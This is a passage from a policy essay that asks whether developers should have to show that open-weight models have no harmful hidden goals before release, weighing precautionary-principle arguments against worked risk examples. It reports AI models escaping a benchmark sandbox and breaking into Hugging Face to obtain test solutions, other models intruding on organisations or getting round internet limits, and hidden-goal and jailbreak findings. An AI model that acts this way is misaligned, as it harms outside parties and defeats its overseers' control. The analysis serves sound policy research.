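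In *Whose Precaution After All?*, Wiener (2003) rejects rules that forbid any activity until its proponents show that it would cause "no harm". Drawing on his earlier chapter *Precaution in a Multirisk World*, he argues that such a rule is "tantamount to a ban" because no activity could pass. Even precautionary regulation would fail, since it may create new risks. His argument counts against making developers prove that release is harmless, but it leaves open a rule with a lower standard of proof, provided that withholding the weights does less harm than it prevents.

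### Dependence on a few firms

Ben Brooks makes the economic case against withholding weights in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He argues that if the most capable models are all closed, everyone who needs one must rent it from a handful of companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". A business that has the weights can inspect a model before relying on it, adapt it to its own work and keep its data in-house, while a customer of a closed service has to trust the provider's promises about privacy.

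Brooks points out that developers had by then shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. People clearly value open weights. But these versions are based on models that were already public, and they would remain available if developers withheld a more capable model. The figures therefore don't measure how much users would lose by waiting for the next one.

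He also acknowledges that openness might not end the dependence. Frontier models cost so much to train that only a few rich firms may be able to publish them, perhaps only for a time and under restrictive licences. The open letter that NVIDIA published in July 2026 adds the security concern that relying on a few closed models gives society a few single points of failure.

Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and to restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. But he would accept, if necessary, a law requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. Such a law would be close to Stewart's "best available technology" version of precaution, because an inconclusive audit would not stop a release.

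Dependence seems to me a real cost of the requirement, though a gradual one.

A government can regulate a dominant provider or lift the hold later, but by then businesses that built their systems around a closed service may find it expensive to leave.

### Defenders without capable tools

The best evidence that withholding weights could leave defenders worse off comes from an attack on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models were not supposed to reach the wider internet, but they did so through a previously unknown flaw in software called Artifactory. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to get them. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while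 OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters.

Hugging Face's staff then wanted AI models to help them analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so no credentials left the company. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

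An open model clearly helped a defender here, but the episode's support for open weights is weaker than it first looks. The safeguards on hosted models were the obstacle, and a provider that had vetted Hugging Face's security team in advance could have relaxed them. Hugging Face says that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Withholding GLM-5.2 would have made a difference, but because it was already public, the defender didn't need a newer model to be released.

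The incident also complicates the case for keeping weights closed, because the attack came from closed models. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Developers can fail to notice what a model is doing on their own servers. Once OpenAI knew, however, it deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, something it could not have done to copies on other people's computers.

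Hugging Face was one of the 25 original signatories of the industry letter, which appeared eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the total later passed 70 companies, including Google. The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he thinks a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise.

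Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Both may be right about their own examples. A security team needs much the same skills as an attacker and can often fix the flaws it finds in its software, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus overnight.

Even in computer security, attackers and defenders with access to the same model may not be equally matched. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected the advantage to shift towards attackers as models improved. Attackers can remove a model's safeguards and study its weaknesses, while researchers need time to find fixes and can't make everyone install them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed.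 Both attackers and defenders can use these models.

This dispute is mostly about misuse, but hidden goals complicate it. Security teams give a model their logs, their credentials and sometimes control of their systems, so a harmful hidden goal would hurt them more than almost any other users. They therefore lose the most from a developer withholding a model if the model has no such goal, which the developer hasn't been able to show.

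### Less outside study

Withholding weights could also make hidden goals harder to find. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, observes that open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals do safety research without a model of their own. They can study a model's internal workings, for instance, which an ordinary customer of a closed service can't. In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the team without the weights or the training data failed to find the hidden objective.

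A closed model with a hidden goal could stay in service longer because fewer people can examine it. In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a risk offset, since the requirement could prolong people's exposure to the hidden goals it is meant to protect them from.

The size of the offset depends on whether researchers need the particular model the developer withholds. They can develop many auditing methods on models that are already public. The loss is greater if a problem, such as an ability to recognise nearly every test, appears only in the most capable models. NTIA raises a related difficulty for regulators, who may get evidence of a new danger only after someone has developed or released a model that poses it.

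However, outsiders who find a hidden goal in a published model can only warn its users and help the developers of later models. Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Neither he nor the signatories offer a measurement that would show who is right.

### Less tested substitutes

Regulators have often worried that a ban will push people towards something worse. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple gives the example of the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives were perhaps no safer and had been studied less. He adds that nobody knew how common such cases were, and that many, if not most, safety measures worked without obviously shifting risk.

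The most likely substitutes for American open models are Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants regular American releases, reports in its proposal *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American models. In late 2024, Chinese open models handled 1.2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 per cent.

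The same proposal cites tests suggesting that some of these models are less safe:

- In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on DeepSeek's most secure model, which then complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests. American reference models complied with 8 per cent.
- The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even if the subject had nothing to do with the task.
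- In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

Resistance to jailbreaks is relevant to misuse but provides little evidence about hidden goals. The coding results are more relevant, because a tester who never mentioned Tibet or the US government would not have seen the difference. But the testers did not measure why the models behaved as they did, and the pattern could be an accidental result of training. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Open models are also not necessarily weak. In the government's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss was at least as hard to hijack as any of the DeepSeek models.

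These figures show that many people use substitutes and that some substitutes have worrying faults, but not how many people would switch to one if a developer withheld a particular model. The Manhattan Institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to their low prices and to irregular American releases. Some would-be users of a withheld model might pay for a closed one, keep using an older one or do without.

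This worry is also in some tension with the worry about dependence. A company that switches to a worse open model hasn't become dependent on a closed provider, so critics shouldn't count the same user under both harms, though each could happen to different users. If one country adopted the requirement, many users would probably turn to foreign models. If every major country enforced it, fewer could do so, and more would depend on closed services.

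### Marginal risk and its limit

People who favour open release often reply to warnings about a new model by pointing out that similar models are already available. NTIA turned this idea into a test in 2024. It proposed that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what exists anyway. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
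2. It is greater for these large models than for other technologies, such as search engines or simpler AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. NTIA reached this conclusion in 2024, when it also judged that no model gave people more help with chemical or biological weapons than the internet did.

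The test works fairly well for misuse. If an open model already helps criminals write malicious software, a criminal who has that model gains little when a developer releases another that is equally good at this.

It works much less well for hidden goals. If the new model secretly inserts flaws into its users' code, that behavior is an added risk even if an equally skilled model without it is already available. The third condition excludes a capability that people can already get elsewhere, but a hidden goal belongs to a particular model. A developer who shows that its model is no more capable than its public rivals has therefore answered one question about misuse, but hasn't shown whether the model has hidden goals.

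Models that share an origin are an exception. If a developer builds its model on another's weights, the new model may inherit the old one's hidden goal, so publishing it adds less new risk. The Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models. But publishing such a model can still expose new users to the inherited goal if they trust its developer more than the original one.

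NTIA also warned against taking the comparison too far, arguing that one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. But the comparison can draw attention to what people will use if they can't have the new model.

### How many users would have to switch

The requirement could backfire if organisations use a riskier model instead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of having a harmful hidden goal, and that 1,000 organisations would use it if its developer published the weights. The main substitute is a less tested open model with a 3 per cent chance of having such a goal. Suppose also that the damage a harmful model does is proportional to the number of organisations that run it.

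If the developer publishes the weights, the expected number of organisations running a model with a harmful goal is 1 per cent of 1,000, or 10. (This is an average over two possibilities, that all 1,000 run such a model or that none do.) If the developer withholds the weights and a fraction *s* of the organisations switch to the substitute, the expected number is 3 per cent of 1,000*s*, or 30*s*. Withholding lowers exposure only if 30*s* is less than 10, so fewer than a third of the organisations must switch.

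| Would-be users who switch | Expected number exposed if published | Expected number exposed if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 33.3% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 10 | 18 |
| 100% | 10 | 30 |

The threshold is the first model's chance of a harmful goal divided by the second's. If both chances were ten times smaller, the threshold would still be a third. This helps a regulator, who may be able to judge that one model is riskier than another without knowing how risky either is.

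The threshold changes under other assumptions. Suppose that publication would also have attracted 200 organisations that already use the substitute. Withholding the weights keeps their chance at 3 per cent, when publication would have lowered it to 1 per cent. Exposure is then 12 with publication and 30*s* + 6 without it, so withholding helps only if fewer than a fifth of the original 1,000 switch to the substitute.

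However, if the withheld model is so much more capable that its hidden goal would do five times as much damage per user, withholding reduces expected harm even if everyone switches. Release would then cause 50 units of expected harm, and withholding at most 30. Closed access, by contrast, can slightly lower the threshold, from a third to 30 per cent. If half of the would-be users buy access to the same model on its developer's servers, and monitoring there prevents four-fifths of the harm, they still contribute the equivalent of one exposed organisation.

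If a single copy could do all the harm, for example by spreading itself or by attacking something that everyone relies on, the number of users no longer matters. The substitute is already public and somebody will be running it, so its 3 per cent risk is present whether or not the new model is released. If the two models' risks are independent, releasing the new one raises the chance that at least one of them has a harmful goal from 3 per cent to 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or about 4 per cent. Withholding it therefore reduces the risk however many users switch, but leaves about three-quarters of it in place.

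Withholding the weights reduces the risk by less if a copy on the developer's own servers could do the same harm. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can still act outside its developer's systems when its weights are private. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, thinks that risks to the survival of civilisation make the strongest case for precaution, because nobody could learn from experiencing such a catastrophe. He adds that regulators must still assess the trade-offs, including those between one catastrophe and another.

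### Closed and vetted access

Regulators can sometimes reduce both the target risk and the countervailing one. When they discovered that airbags were killing children, they had children sit in the back and introduced airbags that adjusted to the occupant. Wiener calls a change that reduces several risks together a "risk-superior move".

Seger and colleagues propose something similar for AI. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and watches for problems before going further. With structured access, the developer gives particular people the kind of access their work requires. NTIA mentions a version in which vetted researchers receive the weights but the public does not.

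Independent auditors could preserve much of the benefit of outside study by examining the weights and the training data before release, when finding a hidden goal could still prevent the release. A developer might choose lenient auditors, which is a reason for a regulator to make the choice instead.

A model whose weights are withheld would help defenders less reliably. A provider could approve security teams ahead of time and relax its safeguards for them, but a small organisation might discover only after an attack had begun that it needed approval. It would also have to send its data to the provider unless it received the weights, and somebody could leak or steal each extra copy. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

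Dependence is the risk that vetted access reduces least, because someone else still decides who gets the model and on what terms. Vetted access also won't stop many users who chose open models for their price from switching to another model. Seger and colleagues accept that the alternatives to open release have shortcomings, and argue only that some models will be risky enough to make those alternatives preferable.

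### Counting trade-offs within the rule

A legislature could keep the burden of proof on developers and still consider the risks of withholding the weights. One standard Sachs lists in his defence of strong precaution would require the proponent to show that an activity's benefits outweigh its risks. Under such a rule, a developer could argue that withholding the weights would make people less safe.

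Part of this argument could be tested. Anyone can download an open substitute and give it the same audit as the new model. If the audit finds serious problems only in the substitute, that is some evidence for release, although two clean audits would leave the comparison unsettled. Regulators could also track where users go when a developer postpones a release, as happened in 2025 with Meta's largest Llama model. A developer would have reason to exaggerate how many users would switch and how bad the substitute was, so there is a good case for requiring it to supply the evidence.

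Many critics of restrictions accept some duty to test. Brooks would allow compulsory outside evaluation, and the Manhattan Institute would have laboratories publish only models that have passed independent risk evaluations. The institute also says the burden of proof "should not rest on the user". These proposals differ from the no-hidden-goals requirement mainly in what a developer must show and what happens when an evaluation is inconclusive.

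Counting trade-offs would change some decisions. Suppose the rule limited the chance of a harmful hidden goal to 0.1 per cent. The model with a 1 per cent chance would fail, but if trade-offs counted, its developer could still publish it by showing that more than a third of its would-be users would otherwise switch to the substitute with a 3 per cent chance. That evidence would not help if a single copy could do all the harm, because publication would then add to the risk whatever the users did.

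## Would the rule forbid everything, or stop every release?

Critics who call strong precaution paralysing may be making a logical charge or a practical one. The logical charge is that a precautionary rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, so nobody can follow it. The practical charge is that people can follow the rule, but nothing ever satisfies it, so a temporary hold becomes a permanent ban. A reply to the logical charge may not answer the practical one. Ahteensuu (2007) similarly distinguishes the claim that the precautionary principle is flawed in itself from the claim that it is wrong for a particular context.

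### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein makes the logical charge, rejecting strong precaution because it leads "in no direction at all" rather than in a bad one. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water, where the Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might lead to more than a hundred deaths a year. But each year the new limit would cost over $200 million and might save as few as five lives.

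Spending on that scale may also cost lives, as Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, points out, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, $200 million a year would cause between 4 and 29 deaths. Sunstein grants that the link is disputed, but his argument needs only the possibility:

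1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, until someone shows that it is safe.
2. Keeping the old limit might cause deaths from arsenic.
3. Adopting the new limit might cause deaths by making people poorer.
4. Any other limit might cause deaths in one way or the other.
5. Nobody can show that any of these options is safe.
6. Therefore the principle forbids them all, although the government has to choose one.

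Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new activity might do and miss its possible benefits. They also judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, which is why air travel worries them more than heat waves. An AI model that escapes its developer's control makes a more memorable story than a flaw that a security team missed because it lacked a good model.

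Sachs replies that Sunstein criticizes a version of the strong principle that is easy to refute. Sunstein's version calls for regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost, whereas most versions let an activity go ahead once its proponent shows that the risk is tolerable. Sachs also denies that a speculative risk has to count as much as a documented one. In 2008, for example, Congress banned several phthalates, chemicals that can disrupt sexual development, from children's toys, even though manufacturers might conceivably have switched to something worse.

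### A rule about one act

The no-hidden-goals requirement avoids the logical charge more simply, because it covers only open-weight release, whereas the first step of Sunstein's argument covers every course of action. The requirement allows a developer that can't meet the burden of proof to sell access to the model or shelve it, even though both options carry risks.

Sunstein could answer that the rule gives guidance only by ignoring other risks, which is his complaint about precaution in general. The rule's supporters have to explain why a possible hidden goal is reason enough to forbid publishing a model but not to forbid closed access to it, given that the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were closed.

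Supporters can't solve this problem by extending the rule to every use of a model. A developer would then have to show that a model had no harmful hidden goal before running it at all. Auditors mostly have to run a model to test it, so the rule would forbid the audits needed to satisfy it, and Sunstein's charge would be correct. Any workable version therefore has to allow some use of models that may have hidden goals.

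The obvious place to draw the line is where the developer loses control of the model. A company that discovers a hidden goal in a closed model can withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights it has released. That is a reason to ask for more evidence before open release, but hidden goals in closed models still matter. A law that required extensive evidence before weights are published, but none from a closed service with millions of users, would be hard to defend. Anthropic's call for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, is more consistent.

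Sunstein considers the reply that in some cases, such as global warming, one risk deserves the most attention. He accepts this as a sensible revision of the precautionary principle if regulators also weigh the other risks. His objection then amounts to requiring regulators to compare the dangers of releasing the weights with those of withholding them, and a legislature can write that requirement into the rule.

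### Trivial or incoherent

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) describes a common complaint about the principle. According to this complaint, weak versions are trivial because nobody claims that precautions require certainty, and strong versions are incoherent because they forbid the measures they recommend.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers both halves in his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that the weak version is not trivial, because if uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, governments should not use decision procedures that can't recommend anything until every cost and benefit has a figure. Some laws have required procedures close to this.

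Steel answers the other half by requiring a strong version to specify three things: the kind of harm that triggers it, how much evidence of that harm is needed, and what precaution to take. Boyer-Kassem quotes one of his formulations, under which an activity should be "phased out or significantly restricted" if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel then checks whether the precaution would trigger the same rule. A moderate carbon tax would raise prices, but no plausible mechanism leads from higher prices to a catastrophe, so the rule can recommend the tax without forbidding it. If several precautions pass this test, Steel prefers the one with the least harmful side effects.

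The test explains what went wrong in the arsenic example. A rule triggered by any possible death forbids both limits. If only a catastrophe could trigger the rule, it would allow either limit and leave the government to weigh one against the other.

For open weights, the precaution is to keep the weights private. It passes Steel's test unless withholding them could itself lead to a catastrophe by an equally plausible mechanism. Higher prices and dependence on a few firms are harms, but not catastrophes. An attack on a power grid might be a catastrophe if the grid's defenders had no capable model. In that case, regulators would need a different precaution, such as giving vetted defenders access to the model. The same test also supports restricting closed access if a closed model could plausibly cause the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent.

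Steel's method doesn't determine which mechanisms are plausible. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence and graded loss of control only "weakly plausible". Someone who demanded stronger evidence would conclude that the rule doesn't yet apply to hidden goals.

### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to show by mathematical proof that precaution is irrational. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle meets a set of reasonable conditions on decisions that may have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here covers any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. A year later, Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gave a plainer account with four conditions:

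- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some case, it is preferable.
- Archimedes: if a non-fatal outcome becomes likelier at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
- Total order: a person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons fit together, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
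- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the act less likely to do so is preferable.

Peterson proves that nobody can consistently accept all four. A simplified example shows how they conflict. Suppose a treatment gives 60 per cent of patients a headache, gives 38 per cent a fever (which is worse than a headache), and kills 2 per cent. A second treatment causes more fevers and fewer headaches. According to Archimedes, some lower death rate for the second treatment would make the two equally good. Suppose that rate is 1 per cent, with 40 per cent of patients getting a headache and 59 per cent a fever. But according to Precaution, the second treatment is better because it is less likely to kill, so the two can't be equally good.

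Peterson gives up Precaution because he regards the other three conditions as fundamental, but dropping any one of the four may remove the contradiction. Boyer-Kassem would drop Archimedes, which Peterson introduced for this proof and which is not a standard part of decision theory. Archimedes assumes that a large enough change in the chance of catastrophe can always be balanced against ordinary gains and losses. Many supporters of precaution deny this.

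Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's framework requires people to know all the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when people don't know them, as when chlorofluorocarbons unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson's formal version of precaution misstates the idea. The version in the more refined 2006 proof compares acts only by the probability of their most likely fatal outcome. An act with three separate 2 per cent chances of disaster could then rank above an act with a single 4 per cent chance, although its total risk is higher.

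In his reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) pointed out that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the theorem's logical validity. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by his objections to the premises.

Even if Peterson is right about Archimedes, his argument is a weak objection to a bounded-risk rule. Such a rule lets developers publish any model below the limit, including the riskier of two, so it doesn't rank models by their chance of disaster. But if the limit is 1 per cent, a model with a 1.1 per cent chance of a harmful hidden goal stays private however useful it is. Speed limits are just as rigid, and legislatures accept some bad results in return for a rule that officials can apply. A rule that also counted the benefits of release would avoid this rigidity. Peterson's argument is a much stronger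 objection to requiring proof of absence, because that rule allows no risk, whatever the benefit.

Peterson also objects to reversing the burden of proof. He says that many people already believe genetically modified food is safe, and that they shouldn't have to change their minds without a reason. But his objection is about belief, while the requirement is about permission. A government can refuse a driving licence to someone who hasn't taken the test, even if it doesn't believe that she drives badly.

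### Trial without error

Peterson begins his 2007 article with a March 2006 clinical trial in London in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, a new antibody. He argues that a precautionary principle would prohibit most such trials, although they are the only way to learn whether a new drug is safe.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had turned this into a general objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). People learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, making limited mistakes and correcting them. Wildavsky called the alternative "trial without error", a rule that lets people try something only if it is guaranteed in advance to do no harm. Such a rule prevents mistakes, but it also prevents people from learning what is safe. In his view, it can make a society less safe overall by leaving it with less knowledge and wealth to draw on when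 something unexpected goes wrong.

The London trial also suggests a reply. Peterson reports that independent researchers criticised its organisers for giving the drug to all six volunteers at almost the same time, without waiting to see how each one reacted. Dosing them one by one would still have tested the drug, and a mistake could have harmed fewer people. AI developers can take similar precautions by practising audits on models with planted goals, watching a new model in closed use, and publishing weaker models first. The milder forms of the requirement allow all of these steps.

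Wildavsky's objection still has some force, because some faults may appear only when many people modify a model and run it in ways its developer didn't think of. A closed trial can't fully reproduce those conditions.

### How good an audit would have to be

Whether this learning could ever end the hold depends on the standard of proof. In the invented group of 1,000 models used earlier, 50 have a harmful hidden goal. If an audit catches a fraction *d* of these and raises no false alarms, 50(1 − *d*) bad models pass along with the 950 sound ones. The table shows how large *d* must be for a model that passes to satisfy the rule.

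| Highest permitted chance of a harmful hidden goal | Share of such goals the audit must catch |
|---|---|
| 4% | 21% |
| 3% | 41% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| Zero | 100% |

AuditBench success rates range from 22.2 per cent for the hardest models to 58 per cent with the best tool. If audits found real hidden goals at the same rates, developers could already meet a 4 per cent limit and perhaps a 3 per cent one. A 1 per cent limit would require much better audits, but researchers would know how much better the audits had to be.

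Developers could never meet a requirement to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Even an audit that had caught every deliberately planted goal might miss a real one, so the hold on release would never end. The objection that the rule would stop every release is therefore right about this version. A requirement to show "no appreciable risk" would give developers a standard to aim for if the regulator said in advance what counts as appreciable. Otherwise, an agency that gets blamed only for bad releases could keep asking for more evidence.

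Lowering the standard to a 4 per cent limit would let developers publish, but their models would be only slightly safer than unaudited ones, which have a 5 per cent chance of having hidden goals. If audits are weak, a legislature has to choose between a rule that stops nearly every release and one that achieves very little.

### Burdens that applicants already meet

Sachs answers the practical charge by pointing out that American law already prohibits many activities until an applicant shows that they meet a safety standard, and that applicants regularly succeed. Drug licensing is one example. Pesticide makers must get approval before they sell a new product, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires more than a hundred different studies and tests. The operator of a large industrial plant must show by computer modelling that its emissions won't breach air-quality limits. Hazardous-waste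 sites and nuclear power stations also need permits.

Sachs's best example against Sunstein is medical licensing. Every state forbids practising medicine without a licence. This protects patients from untrained surgeons, but it also limits the supply of trained ones. Sachs cites official figures that 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, and that those areas needed another 16,643 primary care doctors. Lives were at risk on both sides, but legislators had no trouble deciding who should carry the burden.

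Such laws can also make exceptions when a ban would create other risks. The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants bans the insecticide DDT but lets countries register to keep using it against mosquitoes. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, sets dates after which companies can't sell substances of "very high concern", but a manufacturer can still get authorisation by showing, among other things, that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risks. A law on open weights could make similar exceptions.

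These examples show that placing the burden of proof on the proponent does not always stop the activity. They are less reassuring about hidden goals. Medical students know which exams they must pass, and plant operators know which pollutants to model. If a state had required medical licences before anyone knew how to examine doctors, it would have banned medicine. Developers of capable models are in a similar position, because there is no accepted test for hidden goals.

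Sachs doesn't claim that the approach suits every risk. He acknowledges that permit systems can be burdensome and prone to political favouritism, and that governments need expensive experts to review the evidence.

### When the regulator carries the burden

Placing the burden of proof on the government can also paralyse a law. Sachs's main example is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which left the EPA to prove that a chemical was too risky. By 2011, when he wrote, about 84,000 chemicals had entered American commerce, and basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand. The agency had ordered tests on about 200, and in 35 years it had restricted five under its main power.

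Manufacturers had little reason to supply the missing data, since evidence of harm could only hurt them. Only 15 per cent of the notices they filed for new chemicals contained any health or safety information. REACH reversed the incentive by making basic data a condition of selling a chemical in quantities of ten tonnes or more.

Asbestos shows how heavy the EPA's burden was. The agency banned most uses of it in 1989, and a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of measures short of a ban. Over the next two decades, the EPA did not use the same power to restrict any other chemical already on the market. Sunstein cites the asbestos ban as a case where precaution conflicts with itself, because the substitutes carry risks too. Sachs draws the opposite lesson, that a duty to analyse every alternative produces "paralysis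 by analysis". Steel's weak principle also excludes decision procedures that impose such a duty. In 2016 Congress amended the law to remove the duty to choose the "least burdensome" measure and to require the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale.

The history of TSCA is a reason not to make a government prove that a particular model has a hidden goal, especially when the developer holds the training data and has no reason to look for one. But the EPA struggled because it faced a demanding standard as well as the burden of proof, and a developer told to prove the absence of hidden goals would be in much the same position. That history is therefore at least as strong an argument for a standard that someone can meet as it is for moving the burden to industry.

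### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently paused some of their own work, and most of those pauses ended. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deploying its latest models. That pause lasted two weeks, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

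OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after one of its agents got round internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

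The summer pauses are some evidence that a hold on advanced AI need not last forever. They are weak evidence about the no-hidden-goals requirement, because the companies imposed them voluntarily, decided when to lift them, and stood to lose money while they lasted. The pauses also concerned observed faults in closed models. Engineers can repair a leaky test environment and check that the repair works, but they have nothing to repair when an audit finds no hidden goal and might have missed one. A hold of that kind will end only if the rule states beforehand what evidence is enough, as the laws on pesticides and factory emissions do.

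## Does irreversibility justify asking for more before release?

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Supporters of the no-hidden-goals requirement cite this asymmetry as a reason to ask for more evidence before open release, even if that means some delay. Economists have studied the same asymmetry since the 1970s, mostly in disputes about developing wild land. Their work supports delay, but mainly where the people deciding will know more later.

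### Option value

The idea comes from two papers on projects that destroy something irreplaceable, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Suppose a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir, but doesn't know whether the plants there have medical uses. It can wait for botanists to study them and still flood the valley if they find nothing, but once it floods the valley, it can't act on anything they would have found. Keeping the choice open until more is known therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value or, for this version of the idea, quasi-option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, waiting only postpones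 the project's benefits.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that analysts tend to replace each uncertain quantity with its average and compare the totals. This understates the case for waiting, because someone who waits can respond to what they learn. The correction is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore new information. But it may be smaller than the benefits lost by waiting, in which case going ahead at once is still right. Arrow and Fisher (1974) had also concluded that irreversibility counts against an action but does not rule it out.

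Later economists questioned how general the result was, especially where people can choose how much of an irreversible action to take. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails for people who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Publishing weights is close to the simple case in the 1974 papers, because a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't.

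Sunstein criticises strong precaution but accepts a principle built on this idea. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay something extra to keep their options open until they know more. This is much milder than the version he calls paralysing, because regulators have to weigh what keeping their options open costs against what it is worth, and may decide against it.

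In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. He separates two more useful meanings: the loss of flexibility that option value measures, and the loss of something that money or substitutes can't make good, such as a species. The argument about open weights rests on the first, because a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the power to respond if the model turns out to be dangerous. Publishing a harmless model is just as irreversible, but it gives no cause for regret.

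### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on learning. Suppose an open model would bring its users a benefit worth 10 in each of two periods, but has a 0.1 chance of having a harmful hidden goal. That goal would cause a further loss of 150 whether the developer releases the model in the first period or the second.

Publishing now has an expected value of 20 − (0.1 × 150), or 5. Since this is positive, an analyst who ignored the possibility of learning more would recommend publishing.

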